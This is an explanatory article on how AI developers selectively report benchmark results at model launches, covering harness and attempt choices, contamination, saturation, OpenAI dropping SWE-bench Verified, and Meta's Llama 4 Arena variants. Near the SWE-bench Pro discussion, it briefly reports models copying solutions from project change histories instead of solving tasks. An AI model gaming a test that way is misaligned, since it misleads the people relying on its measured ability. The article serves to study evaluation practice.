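# Selective reporting of benchmark and safety results in AI model launches

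## How model launches report test results, and where choices enter

Companies that develop AI models publish test results when they release a new one. The announcement usually has a chart comparing the model's scores with those of rival models. A technical report may explain how the company ran the tests, and a system card (some companies call it a model card) describes the model and its results, including those of safety tests. Most of the scores in these launch materials come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, for comparing models. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems.

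The developer runs many of these tests itself and decides which results to publish. Selective reporting means choosing, from the results a developer has or could easily have obtained, to publish some because they are favourable and leave out others. People often confuse it with other faults, so it helps to ask whether a launch score is false, whether it is true but comes from conditions that favoured the model, or whether it is true but the company withheld less flattering results that belonged beside it. Outsiders can expose a false score by repeating the test, but when a company withholds a result, they have no published figure to check.

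### From test to chart

Take an invented company, Larkspur, which is about to launch an invented model, Finch, and wants a coding score for its announcement.

A developer first has to choose a benchmark, and there are many. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) counted 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports and model cards that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. Suppose a developer called Larkspur has a model, Finch, that writes good Python and poor Java. Larkspur therefore picks a benchmark that contains only Python.

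Larkspur then has to decide which version of Finch to test. A developer saves a model's state many times during training, and each saved state is called a checkpoint. It can also finish the same model in several ways, such as for chat or for code, and these versions are called variants. Larkspur publishes the score of its March checkpoint but releases the April one, which costs less to run and solves fewer problems. Versions can also differ in ways unrelated to training. In June 2026, Anthropic published one benchmark table for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. A developer can also test many variants and publish only the best one's results, a practice central to the dispute over Meta's Llama 4 in 2025.

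The harness is the software around a model during a test: the prompts, tools, time limits and retries. The research organisation Epoch AI compared four public code libraries that run GPQA Diamond and found that each words the question differently, with default randomness settings ranging from 0 to 1. These differences hardly mattered on such a simple test. One open model averaged between 74% and 80% depending on the settings, and a score of 77% on 198 questions already has a standard error of about 3 points. The harness matters more in tests of agents, where the model uses tools over many steps. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the harness moved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11% and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. Larkspur spends a month fitting a harness to Finch and runs the rival model in a generic one.

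Test-time compute is the computation a model may use on each question, either to reason longer or to make many attempts. Larkspur gives Finch an hour per problem for the results in the chart, but only two minutes when a paying customer uses it.

A model's score can depend on how many attempts it gets at each question. Suppose Finch answers one question five times and gives 12, 15, 12, 9 and 12, where 12 is right. A single attempt, often written pass@1, is correct three times in five. A majority vote, written cons@k for k attempts, uses the most frequent answer, which here is 12, so Finch gets full credit for the question.

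Suppose the test has 100 questions. Finch always gets 50 of them right. On 30 others, it is right 60% of the time, and its errors are spread over several wrong answers. On the last 20, it is right only 20% of the time and gives the same wrong answer half the time. Its expected score from a single attempt is 50 + 18 + 4 = 72. If Larkspur instead takes a vote, using the most common answer from 64 attempts, the right answer wins on practically all of the 30 questions and practically none of the 20, so the score is about 80. If Larkspur counts a question as solved whenever any of the 64 attempts is right, the score is practically 100. All three scores are accurate, so readers can't know which one a chart shows unless it is labeled.

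Developers often state whether a score comes from a single attempt or multiple attempts. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), the methodology sheet for its Gemini 3.5 Flash model, defines "single attempt" to exclude majority voting and parallel test-time compute. Google DeepMind's page for the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro contrasts this with "multiple attempts", where the system may choose among candidate answers.

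Somebody must also decide what counts as a wrong answer, and this choice sometimes affects the score more than anything else. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), from the newsletter The Batch, describes an extreme case. Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked many science questions, so the testing company Vals AI scored GPQA Diamond twice. The score was 93.18% (second place) when a weaker Claude model answered the blocked questions, and 55.56% (94th place) when every refusal counted as a failure. A score can also leave out some questions entirely. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for two of its models because of trouble with the test infrastructure. A model that solves 70% of 477 problems would solve between 66.8% and 71.4% of the full 500. Larkspur excludes the problems on which Finch ran out of time.

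A score alone does little to sell a model, so the chart also needs baselines, which are rival or earlier models whose scores appear for comparison. The developer can test rival models itself, copy the scores their makers published, or take scores from a public leaderboard. Google used all three methods in its sheet for Gemini 3.5 Flash and said which scores came from which. Each method has a weakness. A copied score comes from someone else's test harness, while a developer testing a rival's model has little reason to take as much care as it does with its own. The developer also chooses which rival models to show. Larkspur compares Finch with the rival's spring model, although the rival's autumn model is already on sale.

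The last choice is which results to publish. Suppose Finch and its rival are equally good, and Larkspur has run twenty benchmarks. Chance alone will put Finch ahead on about ten. If Larkspur publishes only those ten and the rival's developer publishes only the other ten, each chart will show its own model winning every benchmark, and every figure will be correct. A suspicious reader could treat each missing result as a loss. Some economic models predict that readers will do this until everyone discloses, a process called unraveling, but readers must first know which results are missing.

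### What selective reporting is not

*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech et al., 2024) lists more than forty ways a developer or researcher can undermine a reported result without committing outright fraud, and sorts them into contamination, cherry-picking and misreporting. Contamination means that information about the test reaches the model. Cherry-picking means choosing among runs, settings, tests or comparisons to get a better result, and misreporting means describing the work in a misleading way. Most of Larkspur's choices are cherry-picking. Leaving out ten losses could also count as misreporting, but the distinction between the two does not seem important. It matters more to distinguish them from contamination, training towards a test and fabrication, because each of these needs different evidence.

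Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes four routes. Training data scraped from the web may include the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its problems. Later training sets may contain questions modelled on the benchmark. A developer may also include test items on purpose, but the other three routes require no intent. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from the programming site Codeforces if they had appeared before 5 September 2021, but solved none of those added later. Publishing every result does not solve this problem, because the contaminated results would still be among them.

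Researchers disagree about whether it is acceptable to train a model towards a test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about the test during training, short of training on the test questions themselves. For example, a developer might add many multiple-choice questions to the training data because the benchmarks are multiple-choice. The three researchers do not regard this as malpractice. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) calls a similar practice "biased overtraining" and treats it as deceptive.

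Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 models, some trained before November 2023 and some later, adjusting for the computing power used in training. The later models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. When the researchers gave every model the same extra practice on the type of task, the advantage disappeared. The models were small or medium-sized by today's standards, so the exact figures will not carry over, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the later models were simply better for the same computing power. Whether training a model for the type of task in a test counts as cheating depends on what the score is supposed to measure. It is product development if a buyer wants a model that answers multiple-choice questions, but it misleads a buyer who reads the score as a measure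 of general ability, even if the developer has reported every result.

Fabrication, meaning a reported score that no test produced, appears to be uncommon. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), Chan calls outright fraud rare and finds that specific claims about benchmark performance are almost always correct, even when the headline is misleading. This is the judgement of one researcher who works on model evaluations, and nobody has counted the cases. It does fit the incentives, because anyone with the money can run a public benchmark on a model once it is on sale. A company that invents a score therefore risks being caught, but it risks little by choosing a favourable test setup or leaving out a result.

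### Who relies on the numbers, and why few can check them

Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's research centre, describe benchmarks as part of how companies market themselves to customers and investors. Journalists pass on companies' claims, and Chan complains of breathless headlines that repeat a company's own description of its model. Governments have begun to write benchmarks into law. Under the EU AI Act, benchmarks help determine whether a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its developer.

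For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in research, product development and policy, all in the United States and some recruited through other participants. Most were content to use benchmarks to compare models, but in product and policy work they often found the scores insufficient for real decisions and ran their own tests. A low score could stop a deployment, but a high score did not guarantee one. Nineteen interviews cannot establish how buyers in general behave, but if the pattern holds, selective reporting is more harmful than it looks, because buyers act on the low scores that developers are most tempted to leave out.

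Reported scores are hard to check. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiled about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. About 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting that an outsider would need to rerun the test, such as the randomness setting or the limit on answer length. In 180 pairs that both the developer and an outsider had reported, the outsiders' entries included 16.6% of these settings on average and the developers' entries included none. The database draws on automatic converters and leaderboards, and it may have missed settings that a company stated in a long report or reruns published elsewhere, so the true gaps are probably somewhat smaller.

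Someone who has all the settings still needs access to the model to rerun a test. Larkspur's March checkpoint, for instance, is not for sale. Many firms host open models, but Epoch AI found that some hosts cut answers short or returned errors, so a low rerun score may reflect the host more than the model. Closed models come with conditions on their use. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic required all prompts to Claude Fable 5 to be kept on its systems for 30 days, and the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because it would have had to hand over its private questions. Nobody outside Anthropic could independently evaluate Claude Mythos 5, because the company had not released it to the public.

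### Innocent reasons for selection

A developer may have a legitimate reason to leave out a benchmark. Some benchmarks are saturated, meaning that the best models score so close together near the top that the results no longer separate them. Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation on 60 benchmarks with an index S = exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. When the gap is small relative to its standard error, R is close to 0 and S is close to 1. They found high saturation, defined as an S of at least 0.7, in 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

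That count depends heavily on how they computed the error. They replaced the number of questions with its square root, so a test of 400 questions counts as one of 20. This widens the error and raises the index. When they used the actual number of questions, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order, but fewer than one in five stayed in the same saturation category. It seems safe to say that many popular tests no longer separate the leading models, but not to put the share at half.

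Tests can also become saturated quickly, meaning that the top models all score near the maximum. In February 2026 Akhtar and colleagues still gave ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example of a benchmark that had not saturated. In October and November ARC Prize listed five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with an identical 98.5% on its first version. Readers lose nothing if a company leaves that version out of its next chart. When a company says it dropped a test because it was saturated, readers can check whether its rivals' scores are also near the maximum.

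An announcement has no room for 190 benchmarks, and a chart with eight rows is easier to read than one with eighty. These are weaker reasons for leaving results out of a technical report or system card, where another table is easy to add.

A developer may also leave out a test because it is irrelevant to the model's purpose. A small, cheap model for sorting e-mail does not need a score in research mathematics. Some comparisons are impossible. Google gives no rival scores for one test of very long documents because the text does not fit into the other models. An outdated baseline can be innocent too. Companies update their models without much notice, as Chan points out, and outsiders then struggle to tell which version to compare with. Purpose is the hardest of these reasons to check, because a developer can decide what a model is for after seeing the scores. The best evidence is whether the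 company brings back a test it left out as irrelevant once its next model of the same kind scores well on it.

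## Which benchmarks developers put on their launch pages

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded every benchmark they found in the launch announcements that 11 developers published in 2025. They chose the developers based on their standing on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers, and their place among the notable models in Stanford's AI Index. Seven are Western (the Allen Institute for AI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). The developers made 139 releases that year, and the announcements for 112 of them named at least one benchmark. In total, the announcements named 231 different benchmarks.

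The researchers read only the main announcement, usually a blog post or press release, because they wanted to know what companies tell the general public. They excluded system cards, developer documentation and research papers. They counted two ways of scoring the same test as one benchmark unless the tests worked differently, and in the analysis they counted several sizes of one model as one release. They sorted the benchmarks into 22 categories according to what each benchmark's creators say it measures. One researcher did the sorting and the other two reviewed it, so the findings about categories are less reliable than the simple counts.

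### Many tests, few of them shared

Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's releases. Of those, 89 (38.5% of all benchmarks) appeared in a single release and 57 appeared in more than one. At least two developers used the remaining 85.

The most common benchmark, AIME 2025, appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements Baack and colleagues analysed. If developers chose their benchmarks independently, two launches picked at random would both include it about 22% of the time. The tenth most common benchmark appeared in 24.5% of announcements and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

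The researchers ranked the benchmarks by multiplying the number of developers using each one by the number of releases showing it, then taking the square root. A benchmark that one developer shows in 16 releases scores 4, the same as one that four developers show in one release each. This makes it harder for a developer with many releases to push its own favourites to the top. The table gives the ranks of six well-known benchmarks, including separate ranks for closed models and for open-weight models, which anyone can download.

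| Benchmark | Content | Overall | Western | Chinese | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 2 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 3 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| MMMU | college-level questions with images | 6 | 2 | 30 | 2 | 11 |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairs to real software | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
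| Humanity's Last Exam | difficult academic questions | 9 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

MMMU may rank so low among Chinese developers simply because many of their releases handled only text. In announcements of closed models, 23.7% of the benchmarks appeared just once, compared with 39.3% for open-weight models. There were only 35 closed releases and 94 open-weight ones, and a smaller sample would normally have a larger share of one-off tests. So developers of closed models, who sell access to them, seem to repeat the same tests more than developers of open-weight models do.

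Developers label the same benchmark differently, which can make results hard to compare across launches. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have listed it under reasoning, a label that can let a company claim progress in reasoning based on a programming score. xAI moved it from coding to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

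Companies also write more of the benchmarks. Of the people who wrote the 231 benchmarks, 43.9% worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks published in 2025 the shares were 49.3% and 33.0%, and among those that Western developers showed, industry's share was 64.5%. These figures count people, so benchmarks with more authors weigh more, and "industry" includes firms that have no model to sell. Developers had written or helped to write 36 of the benchmarks on which they then reported their own models. OpenAI showed 10 of its own. More than half of the 36 dated from 2025.

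The practice continued in 2026. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 highlighted BioMysteryBench, a biology test Anthropic had developed. A company that writes a test sees its own model's score before anyone else can run the test, and can shelve the test if the score is disappointing.

Baack and colleagues found that 71.9% of the benchmarks had come out in the last three years, including 31.6% in 2024 and 28.1% in 2025. Developers took up tests of agents especially quickly. For example, all 12 tests of strategic planning in the dataset were new in 2025. The researchers name SWE-bench Verified as the fastest-adopted benchmark of 2025, but OpenAI had published it in August 2024, so part of its apparent speed comes from a dating error.

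MMLU, which dates from 2020, still ranked tenth, so some benchmarks stay in use for years. But one year of announcements cannot show how long a developer used a benchmark or when it stopped using it.

### Why the counts do not prove cherry-picking

Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite the 2025 counts as evidence that developers cherry-pick their tests. The counts are consistent with cherry-picking, but they could look much the same without it.

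The 139 releases include models for very different jobs. A video generator and a coding model would not be expected to share many tests, and the dataset has separate categories for translation, semantic search and generating images or sound. Timing also inflates the number of one-off benchmarks. A test that came out in November had few launches left in which to appear, and one that developers abandoned in January looks as if they used it only once. Some of the 57 benchmarks that one developer used repeatedly may not be cherry-picked either, because they may be in-house tests that the company reports at every launch, whether the score is good or bad.

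Leaving out system cards also matters because a benchmark missing from the announcement may appear in one. For example, none of the 231 benchmarks tests for safety or bias, but developers usually report those results in the system card. Moving a poor score to a document that few people read is still selective reporting, but it is much milder than withholding the score.

The biggest obstacle is that the dataset records which tests appeared but not the scores. If one company ran ten benchmarks and published all ten, while another ran sixty and published its best ten, their entries would look identical. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know about the fifty the second company left out.

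### Comparing reported tests with unreported ones

Outsiders cannot see results that a developer withholds, but they can often run the tests it left out. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to check whether models do better on the tests that developers report. Most of the team works at Epoch AI, but two members work at Google DeepMind, which funded the research and is one of the developers it examines.

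Their method puts models and benchmarks on a single scale:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the slope, meaning how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit more capable scores 73% on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and 95% on one with a slope of 3.

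The team fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they fixed both by assigning one benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, is at 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

To check for gaming, the team called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight developers had ever publicly reported a score on it. Unreported benchmarks tended to be newer and harder, so the team kept only benchmarks from 2024 or later. That left nine reported benchmarks, which they compared with the ten unreported ones that had the most data. They estimated every model's capability once from each set. The two estimates needed a common anchor, so they added one benchmark to both sets and repeated the analysis with each benchmark as the anchor.

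On average, models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks. The paper describes this as a sixth of a year's progress, or two months, though at its main estimate of 0.55 units a year it would be about two and a half months. To test whether chance could explain the gap, the team randomly split the benchmarks into two sets 100 times for each anchor. Differences at least as large were fairly common, with p-values from 0.1 to 0.37 and an average of 0.22. The team found no statistically significant evidence that developers optimised for benchmarks or reported them strategically.

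With only 19 benchmarks, though, the test could have missed a sizable gap. The paper doesn't estimate how large a gap the test could detect, but its figures allow a rough estimate. If the differences from random shuffles are normally distributed around zero, a gap of 0.12 with a p-value of 0.22 implies a standard deviation of about 0.10 if the test was two-sided, or 0.16 if it was one-sided. The observed gap would then have to be about 0.19 to 0.26 units, or four to six months of progress, to be statistically significant. The true gap would have to be about 0.27 to 0.39 units, or six to eight months, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

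Those gaps are large compared with the differences between the top models. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, so an advantage big enough to lift a model from tenth place to first could have gone unnoticed.

The equation also prevents the comparison from detecting a boost that all models share. Suppose every model scores as if it were 0.3 units more capable on the reported benchmarks. The equation can fit those scores equally well by rating the benchmarks 0.3 units easier, which barely changes the capability estimates.

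Selective reporting should produce that sort of difference, since each developer prefers the tests that suit its own model. But the labels obscure it, because a benchmark reported by one developer counts as reported for everyone's models, including those of developers that avoided it. One company's gain on its favourite test then offsets another's loss. Epoch AI also ran some of the tests itself with the same set-up for every model, so those scores don't reflect any special harness a developer used at launch. The null result is some evidence against an industry-wide gap of a year or so between reported and unreported tests, provided the gap varies between models. It is very little evidence of whether a particular company reported tests selectively at a particular launch.

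Another result in the same paper shows that developers can gain by choosing which benchmarks to report. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its general capability predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models beat the prediction and several Claude models fell short. Anthropic would therefore benefit from reporting SWE-bench Verified, and Google from reporting GeoBench. Yet the team found no case of Google, or any of the other seven developers, reporting GeoBench. Google had apparently passed over a test that favored its models, which simple cherry-picking would not predict. It may have thought the test was too obscure to impress readers.

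A more precise study would look at each launch separately and compare the model's third-party scores on the tests its developer showed with its third-party scores on the tests the developer left out.

### When a developer drops a benchmark

A benchmark that a developer drops between two launches is better evidence of selective reporting than one it never reported, because the developer plainly knows how to run it and readers can see that it is gone. In one well-documented case, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified, which it had created in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many problems were faulty, and models had seen the answers.

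OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The most common flaw was a hidden test that rejected correct solutions. In one problem, the test required a function called get_annotation, although the task description never mentioned that name. In other problems, the test checked for features that nobody had asked for. If all the flawed problems were unsolvable, no model could score more than 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

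GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which suggested that it had seen them in training. To find out what models remembered, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three of them, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. OpenAI urged other developers to stop reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer test of the same kind, which it had already been reporting for some months.

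Outside research supports OpenAI's claim that the benchmark has faults, but not that they are as widespread as OpenAI reported. Epoch AI labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect the tasks of 168 benchmarks. The agent independently flagged both of the problems that OpenAI used as its main examples, but found far fewer major flaws overall than OpenAI did. On another coding benchmark, however, it caught only about two-thirds of the faults that the maintainers had set out to fix.

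OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the company later audited the replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too.

| Share of tasks with flaws | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's audits | at least 16.4% | about 30% |
| Wang and colleagues, major flaws | 4.2% | 11.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, major or minor flaws | 11.4% | 31.1% |

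By either count, OpenAI had moved to a test with more faulty tasks than the one it left. Its argument about contamination is stronger, since the same probing turned up fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could recite a complete fix. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories instead of solving the tasks.

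OpenAI also had a commercial reason to stop using SWE-bench Verified, since it was the test where Claude models did better than expected from their general capability. Anthropic highlighted SWE-bench results again when it launched Claude Fable 5, although Cummins-Mburu and colleagues do not say which version. Still, OpenAI's stated reason looks mostly genuine. It published its evidence, included its own model among the contaminated ones, and withdrew its endorsement of SWE-bench Pro when that test also proved faulty. OpenAI would have had little reason to withdraw that endorsement if it had only wanted to escape an unfavourable comparison.

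Developers usually keep reporting a benchmark after faults are found in it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of that test's appearances in 2025 launches came after the criticism. Developers clearly didn't abandon the test, but the figure doesn't show that they became keener on it, because it had come out only in January. Wang and colleagues later found major flaws in 137 of the 500 questions they checked, a much higher share than in SWE-bench Verified.

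When a developer says it dropped a benchmark for being flawed, readers should look at the flaws in the benchmarks it kept. It would help even more if the developer ran the old benchmark one last time and published that score beside the score on the new one.

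## Llama 4: testing many versions and publishing the best

A developer that reports the same benchmark as its rivals can still choose which version of its model to test. The best-documented case is Llama 4, which Meta launched in April 2025 with a score from Chatbot Arena, by then also known as LMArena. The site's users compare anonymous answers and vote for one or declare a tie, and the site converts these votes into a score for each model. If two models are d points apart, the higher-scoring one should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests, ignoring ties. This is 53% for a gap of 20 points and 64% for a gap of 100.

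### The model that scored 1417

Meta released two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, and previewed a larger one, Behemoth. To promote Maverick, Meta's announcement cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog. (Elo is the chess rating system that LMArena originally used.) That score was better than GPT-4o's and slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro's, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Huang and Palazzolo reported in *Llama 4's Rocky Debut* that LMArena ranked this version of Maverick as the best open model.

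The announcement said the score came from an experimental version, but readers could easily miss that Meta had not released it. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that testers soon noticed Maverick performed differently on LMArena than on other platforms, even with the standing instructions Meta recommended. Meta had tuned the Arena version for conversation. A Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company tries "all types of custom variants", as quoted in All Global News' *Meta's Maverick AI Model Performance*.

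Within days, LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). The score of 1417 came from real votes, but for a model that Meta had not released. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests for inspection and promised to add the version people could download. By 11 April that version was in 32nd place, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

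Critics also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on test questions, which would be contamination rather than selective reporting. Meta denied this, and Neowin reported that an executive denied the company had manipulated its benchmark scores. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, attributed outsiders' trouble reproducing the results to differences between cloud services, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*.

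In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, admitted to the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He explained that the team had raised its scores by running some benchmarks on one model and some on another. For example, if one variant scores 80% in coding and 60% in science, and another scores 65% and 75%, a table that uses the higher score in each subject shows 80% and 75%, even though neither variant achieved both.

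LeCun held a senior post at Meta but was leaving to found a company, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* notes. In his published remarks, he names neither the models nor the benchmarks. He did say that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved, which suggests that people inside the company took the matter seriously. Meta had already admitted using a special version for the Arena score, but the claim about the other benchmarks rests on LeCun's word alone. An outside rerun of GPQA Diamond on the released Maverick came within a few points of Meta's figure.

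### How researchers found 27 private variants

Meta had tested many versions on the Arena before the launch. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports 27 unreleased Meta models on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, and 16 more on the separate leaderboard for tasks with images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, Amazon seven and OpenAI two. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which develops competing models. They began the study after asking the Arena's organisers why the site showed a Cohere model less often than models from larger companies.

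The Arena hides the names of the models in a contest, so the team used a program to ask both models "Who are you?" or a longer version of the same question. The program collected 5,864 contests, about 150 a day. Meta's models typically replied "Llama, trained by Meta." The Arena discards votes in contests where a model reveals its identity, and the program voted only for ties, so the study should have had little effect on the scores. The team identified 64 private models from ten providers and could not identify another 14.

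A model's answer about who made it can be wrong. Some of LMArena's own experimental systems gave their name as ChatGPT, and an Nvidia model gave its name as Llama Nemotron because Nvidia had built it on Meta's Llama. The evidence is also stronger for some models than for others. A model called kronus named Meta 73 times, while two of the seven called unicorn-engine did so only once each. A few of the 27 could therefore be another company's adaptations of Llama. But LMArena, which knows who submitted each model, did not dispute this count, though it disputed many of the paper's other claims.

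Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, write that Meta tested 27 variants and released the best. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, likewise writes that Meta published only the top scorer. Both cite Singh and colleagues, who never saw the private scores. The claim that Meta published the top scorer is a plausible guess, since a company has reason to publicize its best result, but some of the 27 may have been versions of Scout or of another model. Meta also did not release the version that scored 1417, so "released the best" is wrong in that respect.

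### How much luck the best of many tries adds

Suppose a developer submits N identical copies of a model to the Arena. Their true scores are equal, but their measured scores differ because each copy meets different users, prompts and opponents. If the developer publishes only the highest score, it will usually be too high. With independent, normally distributed errors, the expected excess is

excess = c(N) × s

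Here, s is the standard error of one copy's score, and c(N) is the average of the highest of N random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

For evenly matched models, Singh and colleagues derive a standard error of 2/√n in the logarithm of the odds of winning after n votes, or about 347/√n Arena points. This is 10 points after about 1,200 votes and 6.3 points after 3,000. The table gives the excess for different numbers of copies.

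| Copies tested | c(N) | Excess with a standard error of 10 points | Excess after 3,000 votes per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 | 10 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 19 | 12 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 | 14 |

Most of the advantage comes from the first ten copies, and going from 27 to 50 adds only a point or two. An extra 20 points would raise the expected share of wins against an equal opponent from 50% to 53%. That difference would matter little to someone using the model but can matter a good deal on a crowded leaderboard.

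New votes gradually reduce the excess because they don't depend on which copy got lucky earlier. If a developer picks a copy after n₀ votes and it then receives n₁ more, a score based on all the votes keeps a fraction n₀/(n₀ + n₁) of the original excess. With 27 copies and 3,000 votes each, the winner's score starts about 13 points too high. After another 3,000 votes it is about 6 points too high, and after 27,000 it is little more than 1 point too high. LMArena could remove the excess at once by discarding the earlier votes. Neither method corrects the score in the launch announcement.

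### Two experiments on the real Arena

Singh and colleagues tried this in March 2025 by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B model without telling the organisers they were the same. One copy scored 1052 (+21/−22) and the other 1069 (+19/−23). Four other models ranked between them.

If these margins are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. LMArena correctly objected that the intervals overlap and that the gap is within the expected noise, but a developer that can choose between the scores benefits from that noise. Choosing the better of two copies would add about 6 points on average, rather than 17.

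The team also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1059 (+18/−23) and 1097 (+29/−25), and nine models ranked between them. If the two versions were equally good, a gap of 38 points or more would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The higher-scoring version was probably better at winning votes, although luck may have widened the gap. These were single trials, so they show that such gaps occur but not how large they typically are.

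### The disputed simulation

Singh and colleagues also simulated a developer that tests many different variants of a model, with an average true score of 1200, and publishes the best. The first version of the preprint put the gain at about 100 points from ten variants. The main text of the May 2025 revision puts it at about 50 points from 20, but its summary box still has the older figure. Neither the accepted NeurIPS abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* nor Singh and colleagues' conference slides give the size of the gain.

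The two figures differ so much because they imply very different spreads in the variants' scores. By the formula above, a gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points in their measured scores, while a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires about 27. Neither gain was measured on real private variants, so it would be a mistake to quote either as the amount Meta gained.

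LMArena made the same objection in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that the paper's choice of variance was arbitrary and that this choice, rather than anything about the Arena, produced the 100 points. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

When the variants are identical, the paper's estimate is close to LMArena's once an error is corrected. An appendix to the paper gives a gain of 17.7 points for the same 50 tests and 3,000 votes, but it uses √(2 ln N), which is 2.80, instead of c(N), which is 2.25. Using c(N) lowers the gain to about 14 points, 3 above LMArena's estimate.

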